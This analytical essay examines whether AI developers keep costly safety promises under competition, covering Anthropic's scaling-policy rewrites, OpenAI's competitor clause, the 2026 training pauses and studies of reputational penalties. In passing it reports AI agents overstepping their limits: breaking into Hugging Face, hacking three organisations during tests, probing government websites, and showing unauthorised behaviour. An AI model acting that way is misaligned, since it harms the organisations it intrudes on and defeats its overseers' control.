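In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same two-player race and compared 60 players per model with 340 of the human participants. In the first five rounds, the humans chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and between 73% and 83% for the three Gemini models. Individual humans differed from one another much more than players of any one model did.

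These figures are weak evidence of what the models would do elsewhere, because the instructions strongly affected their choices. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than disliked it, raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Changing only the story around the game shifted one model's choices by as much as 34 points.

Pham and colleagues also tested whether a model understood the game, but they ran the full test only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the main comparison. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time, so a model can give sensible-looking answers without following the race. The researchers call their findings exploratory. Such models are not suitable stand-ins for AI companies when estimating how much a race weakens a promise.

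### Can competing developers still cooperate?

Askell and colleagues doubt that competition has to ruin safety. Drug companies also gain by being first, but regulation, liability and customers make unsafe products expensive for them. Being first may not be best anyway, because a company that enters a market later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about what customers and regulators want.

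Safety can also attract customers. If they paid enough extra for a trustworthy model, a developer would lose 3 per round after a breach instead of 1. Even with the prize of 100, where a breach gains 6, trust would then survive a 30% chance that each release is the last, compared with 10% without the extra payment.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (Askell et al., 2019) explains that developers can cooperate by taking appropriate precautions while still competing. It says a developer is more likely to take these precautions when it expects others to do the same, and when everyone gains more from safe development or loses more from a shared failure. A developer is also more likely to take them if it would lose little by being the only careful company and gain little by being the only careless one.

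Han and colleagues' race shows how much the first of these can matter. If the setback risk is 70% instead of 60%, a developer facing a safe competitor gets 0.5 by working safely and 0.45 by working unsafely. Against an unsafe competitor, it gets 0 by working safely and about 0.23 by working unsafely. It therefore does better by working safely if it is at least 82% sure that its competitor will too. If the setback risk is 75%, being 60% sure is enough. If the risk is 60%, the developer does better by working unsafely even if it is certain that its competitor will work safely.

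A developer's reputation can be useful among its competitors as well as its customers. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitments can make a race safer. If one company convincingly commits to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off, according to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. OpenAI made an unusually strong promise of this kind in 2018, saying it would "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI first.

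Competitors have to believe the promise, which is difficult because a developer has a better chance of winning the race if it secretly speeds up once the others have slowed down. To check that it is keeping its promise, competitors would need to see how much it spends on safety and how fast its unreleased models are improving. They have even less access to that information than a government or an outside evaluator does.

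## What have developers done when a promise became expensive?

In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop building more powerful models if it could not make them safe enough. It withdrew the promise in February 2026, before it had needed to stop. Nine months later, it delayed a model even though no written promise clearly required it to. OpenAI reserved the option to relax its safeguards if competitors did not use them. It later paused training and shelved a model after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

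### A promise kept at moderate cost

Anthropic was the first company to publish a frontier safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original pledge as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" the company had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

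Anthropic grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels. It designed the third level, ASL-3, mainly to stop people with modest skills from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 the company could no longer make a good case that its newest models were below the danger threshold. It switched on the ASL-3 safeguards, although it could not show that the models had crossed the threshold.

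Holden Karnofsky helped METR devise responsible scaling policies in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) says that the safeguards required researchers to build classifiers, programs that check a model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous content. Other teams had to fit the classifiers into the company's products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and rule on requests for exemptions. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic's models would not have become so hard to misuse without something like the policy. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone at the company knew that leadership had publicly declared the goal and would be embarrassed to miss it.

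In the month the promise came due, Anthropic also made it easier to keep. From 14 May 2025, its ASL-3 security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as an engineer with access to the weights who steals them. Until then, the only insiders it excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The company argued that novices were much more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a released model than by obtaining stolen weights, which is plausible. Karnofsky adds that protecting against such employees would have been unrealistic in the time available. An observer could reasonably conclude that Anthropic will keep a promise that takes a lot of work but will drop the parts it cannot finish.

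### Why Anthropic withdrew the pledge

The next levels would have been far harder to meet. Karnofsky says people generally understood them to require protection against state-backed thieves, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such defences that fast without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version and cited a RAND report that calls the highest standard of weight security "currently not possible".

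The trust game suggests how long a pause an ordinary developer would accept. Suppose it releases four models a year and has a discount factor of 0.95 per release. If it breaks its promise, it earns 3 now and 1 per release afterward, which is worth 22 today. If it pauses, it earns nothing until it resumes and 2 per release from then on. If every customer waits, the developer does better by pausing as long as the pause lasts no more than eleven releases, or almost three years. But if each missed release permanently loses it a tenth of its remaining business, it will pause for three releases at most. So a pledge to pause for as long as safety requires is believable only from a committed developer.

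Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates the company's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strict safeguards are now recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company publishes a roadmap of its own safety goals, which it will grade in public but does not treat as "hard commitments". It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, which outside experts must review once a model is capable enough.

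Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. The first is when it has a significant lead, though it may resume once it no longer believes it has one. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with a similar model, or about to have one, has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither situation is likely to arise often. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. And if eight such competitors each independently had a 90% chance of having strong safety measures, the chance that all of them did would be only 43%.

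The change may already have mattered. Version 3.0 counts a model as "highly capable" if, roughly, it could produce two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, in one year. In November METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. METR used a different baseline and a narrower measure, so its estimate does not show that Anthropic has reached that threshold. But it suggests that the old pledge might soon have forced a decision.

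### The reasons and the critics

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that the company didn't think it made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy itself argues that if one developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the strongest models. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

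Anthropic had also expected its thresholds to produce evidence that would persuade governments to act. Instead, its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not confidently say they were safe, but the results did not show that they were dangerous. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models existed by the time it ended. Karnofsky expects this uncertainty to last a long time. He thinks a company that paused during it would look deluded, and that its competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

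Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the old policy attached an enormous penalty to finding that it had. Karnofsky says he felt great pressure to find that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, or that the safeguards were on track, though he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. If he is right about the pressure, withdrawing the pledge may have made Anthropic's risk reports more truthful, and outsiders should have given less weight to earlier findings that a model was below a threshold, at Anthropic or at any other developer with a similar rule.

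Futurism's *Anthropic Drops Its Huge Safety Pledge* calls the competitive argument a spurious justification. It concedes that Anthropic cannot control its competitors, but argues that the company could still lead by example and that political climates change. This objection is strongest when applied to the timing of the decision. Anthropic acknowledged that it was not yet in the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless developers pressed on, so it could have kept the pledge for longer and seen whether governments acted.

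Karnofsky answers that waiting would have been worse, because dropping the pledge at the last moment would have taught other developers that they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. In the meantime, he argues, staff would have been working to two incompatible plans. He had been pushing for the change since February 2025, which counts against the suspicion that Pentagon pressure prompted it. Both Futurism and NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government* raise that suspicion by noting that the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic's contract that same week. But the Pentagon objected to limits on military use of the models, and removing a pledge to pause training did nothing to address that objection.

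Some readers had never believed the pledge. A commenter on Karnofsky's post wrote that Anthropic's weakening of its commitments "was expected to happen", and objected more to Karnofsky's attitude toward regulation. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, does not believe that any frontier company will slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. In the terms of the trust game, he told the audience that neither Anthropic nor any other frontier company is a committed type.

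### OpenAI's exception for competitors

OpenAI had made its own promise conditional ten months earlier. When it announced its revised Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting its requirements, and check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

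The clause addresses a real difficulty. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a competitor's model, a safeguard on OpenAI's model may inconvenience its customers without protecting anybody. But the clause also lets the least careful developer weaken OpenAI's commitment to the public, and OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met. Using the clause as written would not break OpenAI's promise. Whether or not OpenAI uses it, customers will learn very little about whether the company would keep a safeguard that put it at a disadvantage.

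Anthropic's remaining promises and OpenAI's clause both make a developer's duties depend on what other developers do. Their promises support one another if all of them are careful, but one careless developer may lead the others to relax too. Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened their pledges, according to the Future of Life Institute's index.

### What should an observer infer from an open rewrite?

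A company that wants to escape an expensive promise can break it secretly, define its terms so loosely that they require little, or announce that it is dropping the promise. Anthropic says it considered making the requirements for the higher safety levels easy to meet, but rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Critics can attack an announced withdrawal more easily than either of the other options, so a company that announces one is probably more honest than one that doesn't.

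To see how much an observer should change their mind, suppose that 100 ordinary developers have made promises that have become expensive. Some are candid and announce a change before they stop keeping a promise. The others are secretive and usually stop without announcing it. The numbers of each kind in this example are invented.

| What the developer does | Committed | Candid | Secretive | Total |
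|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the promise | 18 | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Rewrites it openly | 2 | 32 | 4 | 38 |
| Breaks it in secret | 0 | 0 | 32 | 32 |
| Total | 20 | 40 | 40 | 100 |

Two committed developers rewrite their promises because they find the old wording was bad for safety. After seeing an open rewrite, an observer should lower their estimate of the chance that the developer is committed from 20% to 5%. But they should raise their estimate of the chance that it is either committed or candid from 60% to 89%. Either type would give notice before abandoning another promise.

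If the observer cannot detect secret breaches, 62 developers appear to have kept their promise, including 32 that secretly broke it. Only 26 of the 62, or 42%, are committed or candid. An observer who mainly wants a truthful account of a developer's safeguards should therefore trust one that openly rewrote its promise more than one that appears to have kept it. Someone who needs the safeguards to stay in place should still prefer a developer that appears to have kept its promise, because about half of the 62 did.

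When a company admits that it won't hold back a dangerous model alone, it gives governments useful information, because it is in effect telling legislators that they will have to require it to do so. Karnofsky thinks this message is true and worth sending. Candour is less useful when a company gives little notice of policy changes. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no warning. By July 2026 the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the fourth revision since February, so observers have to keep checking the policy to know what it currently promises.

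### The pauses and withheld models of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic also delayed the general release of Mythos, its most powerful model at the time, by four months, according to Amodei's defence of the company's record, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical commentator's blog Tech Trenches, reports that Amodei said the decision had probably lost Anthropic a significant part of a lead of several months.

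In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some of its training. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a longer hold on its largest planned training run, lifted on 28 August. OpenAI's framework called for a halt at "Critical" capability, and a coming model might have reached that level. The pause may therefore count as keeping an expensive promise, even though OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

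Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its own models had hacked three organisations during tests. It later reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments (the simulated tasks on which a model practises) for several weeks.

OpenAI paused again in September. After disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites, it stopped other training and tool use by its most capable models and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models*. On 28 September it halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because its own researchers had concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The company said it had to weigh the model's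 capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Anthropic made the year's last large announcement on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law to slow the development of the most capable models and described steps the company had already taken, including delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's claim that six weeks is "very substantial" when competitors are so close.

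Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that Anthropic was also moving well over 100 people to work on security, alignment and monitoring, many of them from the teams that make models more capable, and had fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company had paused the general release of some new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on the "costly delays" that resulted.

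Anthropic said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, so that people can study a model before developers use it to help build its successor.

The wait loses the company little work for now. If a new model lets researchers work 10% faster than the old one, the company loses about a day and a half of work by waiting two weeks to use it. If the new model doubled their speed, the same wait would lose two weeks of work at the old pace. The rule therefore sets the company back most when it is most needed. Amodei presents these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

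| Developer and date | Promise at stake | Cost | What the developer did | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards for high-risk models | Being more restricted than a careless competitor | Reserved the right to adjust them | The competitor's release may have changed the risks |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | ASL-3 safeguards | Staff time, customer complaints | Kept it, after narrowing the security standard | Could no longer argue that the risk was low |
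| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if safeguards fall short | Possibly years without new models | Withdrew the pledge | A lone pause would not make the world safer |
| Anthropic, February to June 2026 | No release above its own risk threshold (Seoul) | Part of a lead of several months | Held Mythos back | Safety |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Halt development of "Critical" models until it has specified safeguards | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | Paused | Stronger controls after the Hugging Face break-in |
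| Anthropic, August 2026 | None that clearly applied | Several weeks of some training | Paused riskier environments | Better alignment and security |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | No release above its own risk threshold (Seoul) | Training time and a planned release | Paused training, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour by its models |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | None that clearly applied | At least six weeks, and 14 days of restricted use per model | Delayed pretraining, added a waiting period | Better security and alignment |

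Anthropic declined to accept the longest delay in the table. The delays that developers accepted lasted weeks or a few months, which fits the calculation for an ordinary developer that loses customers while it waits.

In the autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that neither company has quite done so, because full access is inconvenient and exposes trade secrets. He still calls the promise an excellent commitment, and the evaluators see more than any outsiders did before.

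### Did concern for reputation cause the delays?

OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence that it cares about keeping its word, because a company with no interest in its reputation might also have paused for two weeks. If OpenAI had kept training its agents under the same controls, it would have risked another break-in, lawsuits and an official investigation. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is slightly better evidence because OpenAI gave up a planned release, but business customers may not want a model that exceeds its authority anyway.

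According to Amodei, no incident or credible threat of one caused Anthropic's November delay. That makes an emergency a less likely explanation, but self-interest could still explain the delay. The company spent part of the time making its weights, its most valuable property, harder to steal. A firm that cared only about profit might also delay a training run until it could protect the resulting model from theft.

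Anthropic's delay gave up some ground to at least one active competitor. OpenAI had shelved a model, which made a delay less risky commercially, but Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of news and commentary. The delay is evidence against the bleakest reading of Kaplan's remark, that the company would never slow down while others raced ahead.

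Expected regulation was probably part of the reason. Amodei said the voluntary steps demonstrated Anthropic's belief in the principles it wanted Congress to adopt. A company that expects a law requiring everyone to wait loses little by waiting first, and it may gain influence over the law. Tech Trenches adds that such rules would burden a smaller developer much more than a company that has just raised $81 billion on the stock market.

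Genuine fear of the models would explain the same acts. Amodei writes that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This new promise to pause depends on what the company's leaders believe, not on a test result. Mowshowitz sees no explanation of why Amodei is confident that he would recognise the danger in time and then stop. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks it would take many years of slowdown to make the risks very small. On his view, a company frightened enough would have done much more than wait six weeks.

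Amodei thinks a good reputation is valuable. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of a responsible practice of the company's, and that he asks them to tell that to the companies they turned down. He made the delay public eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when the company had the most attention.

But Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, in the registration document for its share sale, which listed it as a business risk. If so, Anthropic had decided on the delay at least five weeks before taking public credit for it. The blog's author, who finds the publicity cynical, accepts that Anthropic probably did delay something, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk. He also points out that outsiders never saw the original date and won't see the run begin, and that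 Anthropic released new versions of its main products on 9 November.

The evidence suggests that concern for reputation was one cause of Anthropic's choices, but not the only one. It is more consistent with how the company announced the delay than with the decision to delay. A developer that cared only about its image could have chosen something more visible than a change to an internal schedule. Mowshowitz (2026) also judges the company's record as mixed in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writing that it sometimes does admirable things at substantial cost and at other times is deeply disappointing.

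The November delay gave observers some reason to expect caution from Anthropic, because nothing clearly required the company to delay the model. It did not give them reason to expect that Anthropic would keep a binding promise against its own judgement, which is the reputation the 2023 pledge would have built. Anthropic can be less cautious next time without breaking its word. Amodei has said he will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with the progress by January. An extension would be stronger evidence of caution than the first six weeks, because Anthropic would be giving up more of its competitive position while Google continued to release models. If Anthropic begins training on schedule, outsiders will have only its word that the work was finished.

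## Do customers and investors punish a broken promise?

In other industries, a company that deceives its investors can lose several times as much from lost trust as it pays in fines and damages, while one that pollutes seems to lose little beyond its legal penalties. Many AI safety promises protect people who neither buy from the developer nor invest in it, so polluters may be the better guide to what a developer loses by breaking those promises.

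### Pollution and false accounts

Economists often estimate a reputational penalty from share prices. They measure how far a company's value falls when its misconduct becomes public, adjust for overall market movement, and subtract fines and damages. They attribute the rest to business that investors expect the company to lose because others trust it less.

In *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005) applied this method to companies that broke environmental laws and found that their share values fell by about as much as the legal penalties they faced. According to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova, the researchers collected 478 violations between 1980 and 2000 and measured share returns over two days around the first press report of each. The first report of an allegation lowered share value by 1.69% on average.

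In the 148 cases with known penalties, the legal penalties averaged 2.26% of the company's market value, but the share value fell by only 0.62%, which left no loss to attribute to reputation. Without the cases that first became public at settlement, reputation accounted for about a fifth of the loss, but this estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Companies with larger fines lost more share value, while the type of harm made no clear difference.

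The original study's sample ends before social media and before many investors cared about the environment. But *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the study with newer data and still found no significant reputational penalty on average. Share values also fell by less than in the original study.

The results for false financial accounts are very different. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies against which American authorities brought cases for financial misrepresentation from 1978 to 2002. The companies' shares fell by an average of 25% on the day that news first drew attention to their case.

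Part of such a fall has nothing to do with trust. Suppose a company has assets of $100 million and investors value it at 1.5 times its assets, or $150 million. If its managers claim $110 million in assets, its value rises to $165 million, and when the truth comes out it should fall back by $15 million even if everyone trusts the company as much as before. The researchers estimated this correction from the assets that each company later wrote off. They had enough data to divide up the losses of 384 companies:

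| Part of the loss | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Fines | $5.0 billion | 3.3% |
| Shareholder lawsuits | $8.6 billion | 5.6% |
| Correction of inflated values | $37.4 billion | 24.5% |
| Reputation | $101.5 billion | 66.6% |

For every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar, another 36 cents in legal penalties, and $2.71 from damage to its reputation, about 7.5 times the legal penalties.

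The last row is a remainder, so it includes any error in the other three. It also includes managers' time on the investigation and the cost of new controls, which a company might face even if its customers stayed. But the researchers mostly chose assumptions that would make the remainder smaller. The result doesn't depend on companies that were failing anyway, because reputation accounted for 73% of the loss among the 194 that survived the process.

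The obvious explanation for the difference is who was harmed. Investors who relied on false accounts will lend to the company only on worse terms, and customers may doubt that it will survive to honour its warranties. A polluter's customers, by contrast, get the same product whether or not the factory pollutes a river. Karpoff, Lee and Martin also found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on promises no court would enforce, as Klein and Leffler's theory predicts.

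False accounts also differ from pollution in that they cast doubt on everything else the company has reported, while a polluter may keep honest accounts. An AI developer might therefore lose more by lying about a missing safeguard than by admitting that it had dropped one, even if the same people were in danger.

### Whom do AI safety promises protect?

| Promise | Who is harmed first if the developer breaks it | Closer to |
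|---|---|---|
| Stop a model from helping with biological weapons | The public | Pollution |
| Stop agents from breaking into other organisations | Those organisations | Pollution |
| Keep an agent within the authority a customer gave it | The customer | False accounts |
| Report test results accurately | Anyone who relied on the report | False accounts |
| Protect model weights from theft | The developer's shareholders, then the public | Some of each |

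If a safeguard against biological weapons is like pollution control, the studies suggest that cutting it would do almost no damage to a developer's reputation. Unlike a polluter, the developer would also face no fine, because its promise was voluntary.

A customer such as an accountancy firm has little reason to give up a better model over a broken safety commitment. Its staff would be in as much danger from an engineered virus as anyone else, but moving its account to another developer would hardly reduce that danger.

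### How many customers have to leave?

A boycott does not need to include everyone to deter a breach. Suppose that dropping a safeguard saves the developer k in every release, that its customers' trust is worth v per release, and that a share c of them leave for good from the next release onward. The savings are worth k/(1 − δ) today and the lost trust is worth δcv/(1 − δ), so the developer keeps the safeguard when

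δ × share of customers who leave × value of their trust ≥ saving per release.

In the trust game, the developer saves 1 by breaking its promise, and trust is worth 2. At a discount factor of 0.95, at least 53% of customers would have to leave to deter the developer. If the saving were only 5% of the value of trust, 5.3% would be enough. A fairly small group of determined customers can therefore protect a safeguard only if it costs the developer little relative to the value of trust.

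This assumes that customers who leave never come back. If they return after three releases while the developer keeps saving money, 37% of customers would have to leave to deter it from dropping even the cheap safeguard. A boycott that fades within weeks is therefore a poor deterrent against dropping a safeguard permanently, however many people join it.

### Did customers leave OpenAI or Anthropic?

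Some consumers boycotted ChatGPT in early 2026, after OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon. The boycott suggests that some people will switch suppliers over harm to others, which the pollution studies give little reason to expect. But they were protesting military uses of AI, not a broken promise about tests or safeguards. Critics did accuse OpenAI of leaving out promised safeguards when it released GPT-5.3-Codex that February, but that dispute was about the wording of a table that presumably few consumers had read. Consumers who switched to Anthropic's Claude in protest were also choosing a company that had dropped its own pause pledge in February.

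The number of people who deleted the app would be a poor measure of lost revenue in such a boycott. The company may lose almost nothing when a free user deletes the app, and a paying user may delete it without cancelling the subscription. To apply the formula above, one would need to know how many paying customers left and how many were still gone months later.

Anthropic's sales show no sign that it lost many customers after dropping the pledge on 24 February. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, compared with $2.5 billion a year earlier. *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter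 and $11.5 billion in the second, so it more than doubled in the first full quarter after the change.

Anthropic's revenue might have grown even faster if the company had kept the pledge. If withdrawing it drove away a tenth of the company's business, second-quarter revenue would have been about $12.8 billion without that loss, and no one could tell from the total. The figures rule out a mass departure, but losing a tenth of its business could still deter a developer from dropping a cheap safeguard.

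Demand also depends on the quality of the models. Mowshowitz, who went through Anthropic's share prospectus on his blog, thinks Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter because people disliked several of its Claude Opus models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. He also mentions problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from users of its Fable model, and claims that demand is seasonal. This is one commentator's judgement, but all the causes he lists are things customers experience directly, and he doesn't include the broken pledge.

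Business buyers can leave, but they could also write safety commitments into their contracts. A bank could refuse to buy a model unless the contract required the developer to keep a particular safeguard, or let the bank cancel if the developer weakened its frontier safety framework. The promise would then no longer depend on reputation alone. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors customers may ask for extra contractual protections. But Anthropic gives its dispute with the Pentagon as the reason, and those customers would presumably want protection against losing access to the model. Buyers negotiate over the risks they bear themselves, so they have little reason to use their bargaining power on a safeguard that protects other people.

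The same warning includes "significant reputational harm" from the dispute, whatever the courts decide. Anthropic got into the dispute by refusing to drop its limits on military use. So a developer can lose customers by keeping to its principles as well as by abandoning them.

### What Anthropic told investors

A prospectus tells potential shareholders about a company's business and risks. Anthropic's became public on 26 October 2026. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, while SpaceX's devotes 38 of more than 250, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

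Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that a failure to manage safety risks could harm its brand and financial results, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports. It also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. These warnings are only modest evidence that the company's managers fear for their reputation, because lawyers include almost any risk that could plausibly occur so that investors can't sue over an omission. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, says that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

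Anthropic also told investors that a serious incident at any leading developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. If so, a careful developer gains less from protecting its reputation, because another developer's carelessness can still take that reputation away. A 10% chance per release that another developer's accident destroys public trust in all of them would weaken the incentive as much as a 10% chance that the game ends. In the race for a prize of 100, 10% was the highest chance at which a developer with a δ of 0.95 would still keep its promise.

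Anthropic seems to have been frank about the limits of its caution. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, the company will not slow frontier AI development on its own. It will allow outside evaluations, but it wants any further steps to apply to the whole industry. He also takes it to mean that Anthropic's business will lose to its competitors unless its models start doing much of the work of building their successors. In his view, the company understates both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

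An investor who buys shares on these terms expects Anthropic to keep up with its competitors. If the company later declines to pause, it will have done what it told investors to expect, whereas some shareholders may feel that it has broken its word if it pauses for a year.

Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, made a stronger statement on 19 November, the day the shares began trading. He said the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* also quotes him as promising not to bend to "either business or political pressure". This doesn't quite contradict the prospectus, because Anthropic could hold back a model it thought unsafe while refusing to slow down for the industry's sake. But an outsider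 could hardly ever show that Anthropic had broken this promise, because it depends on the company's own judgement, as does Amodei's promise later that month to stop if he came to doubt that Anthropic could build AI safely.

None of this deterred investors. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed, and raised $81.3 billion. Moran reports that trading opened at $111.50. David Hsu of the Wharton business school pointed out to CBS News that Anthropic wanted investors' money to build more autonomous models even though it admitted that its safety work might not keep up. Some buyers may have preferred Anthropic because they thought it more careful than its competitors, but the price doesn't show how many. It does suggest that withdrawing the pause pledge nine months earlier had not made the company hard to finance.

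Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the prospectus covers how AI could harm Anthropic's shareholders but leaves out harm to everyone else. A prospectus is meant to inform investors about risks to their investment. Investors who rely on it will care about harm to third parties when they expect it to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost sales, much as they seem to have treated pollution.

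### What changes when a developer is listed?

A listed company's managers can see investors respond to their decisions within hours. But the share price reflects expected profit, so it may rise when a company drops an expensive safeguard it had promised, if few customers care about it. The price will fall only if investors expect breaking the promise to cost the company more than it saves.

Outsiders will also struggle to tell from the share price how investors reacted to a particular breach. If Anthropic's shares move by 3% on an ordinary day, no one could distinguish a fall of 1.69%, the average after an allegation of pollution, from chance. Averaging 400 such events would reduce the noise to about 0.15%, but the few large AI developers have broken fewer than 400 promises. A fall of 25%, like that after a company is found to have published false accounts, would be obvious in a single case.

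Once an AI developer lists on a stock exchange, breaking some safety promises may become more like publishing false financial accounts. Investors can also sue a private company that deceives them, but a listed company has far more investors. If Anthropic falsely told its shareholders that a model had passed its promised tests, they could sue, and they might stop believing its other reports too.

But the shareholders' complaint would be about the false statement, not the missing tests. A company that openly withdraws a promise and warns investors about the consequences has not misled them. A stock market listing therefore gives a developer more reason to be truthful about its safeguards than to keep them. It may also lead the company to say less. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about the risks of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A lawyer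 who read that warning would probably advise the company to avoid precise promises, which are easier to prove false.

Investors' hopes for growth make delay expensive. At the offer price, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees and others. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so most of its value lies in profits it has yet to earn. If investors discount future profits by 10% per year and a pause delays all of them by its full length, a six-week pause would lower the company's value by about 1.1%, or $16 billion, which might be hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the share price. A two-year pause would lower it by 17%, or $260 billion, even if every customer waited.

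Anthropic has also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. That $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Customers mostly pay for what they use, while many of these costs are fixed, and NDTV Profit reports a warning that slower growth could strain the company's finances. Anthropic therefore has more to fear from customers leaving, or from a long pause, than a company that could cut its costs when sales fell.

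The money from the listing makes a shorter delay easier to bear. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at $131.8 billion on 30 September, before the share sale added about $79 billion. A company with that much money can survive a few bad months, so it should have a higher discount factor than a start-up that needs to raise funds soon. Amodei made much the same argument on the day of the listing, saying that a stronger financial position strengthened the company's resolve to do the right thing.

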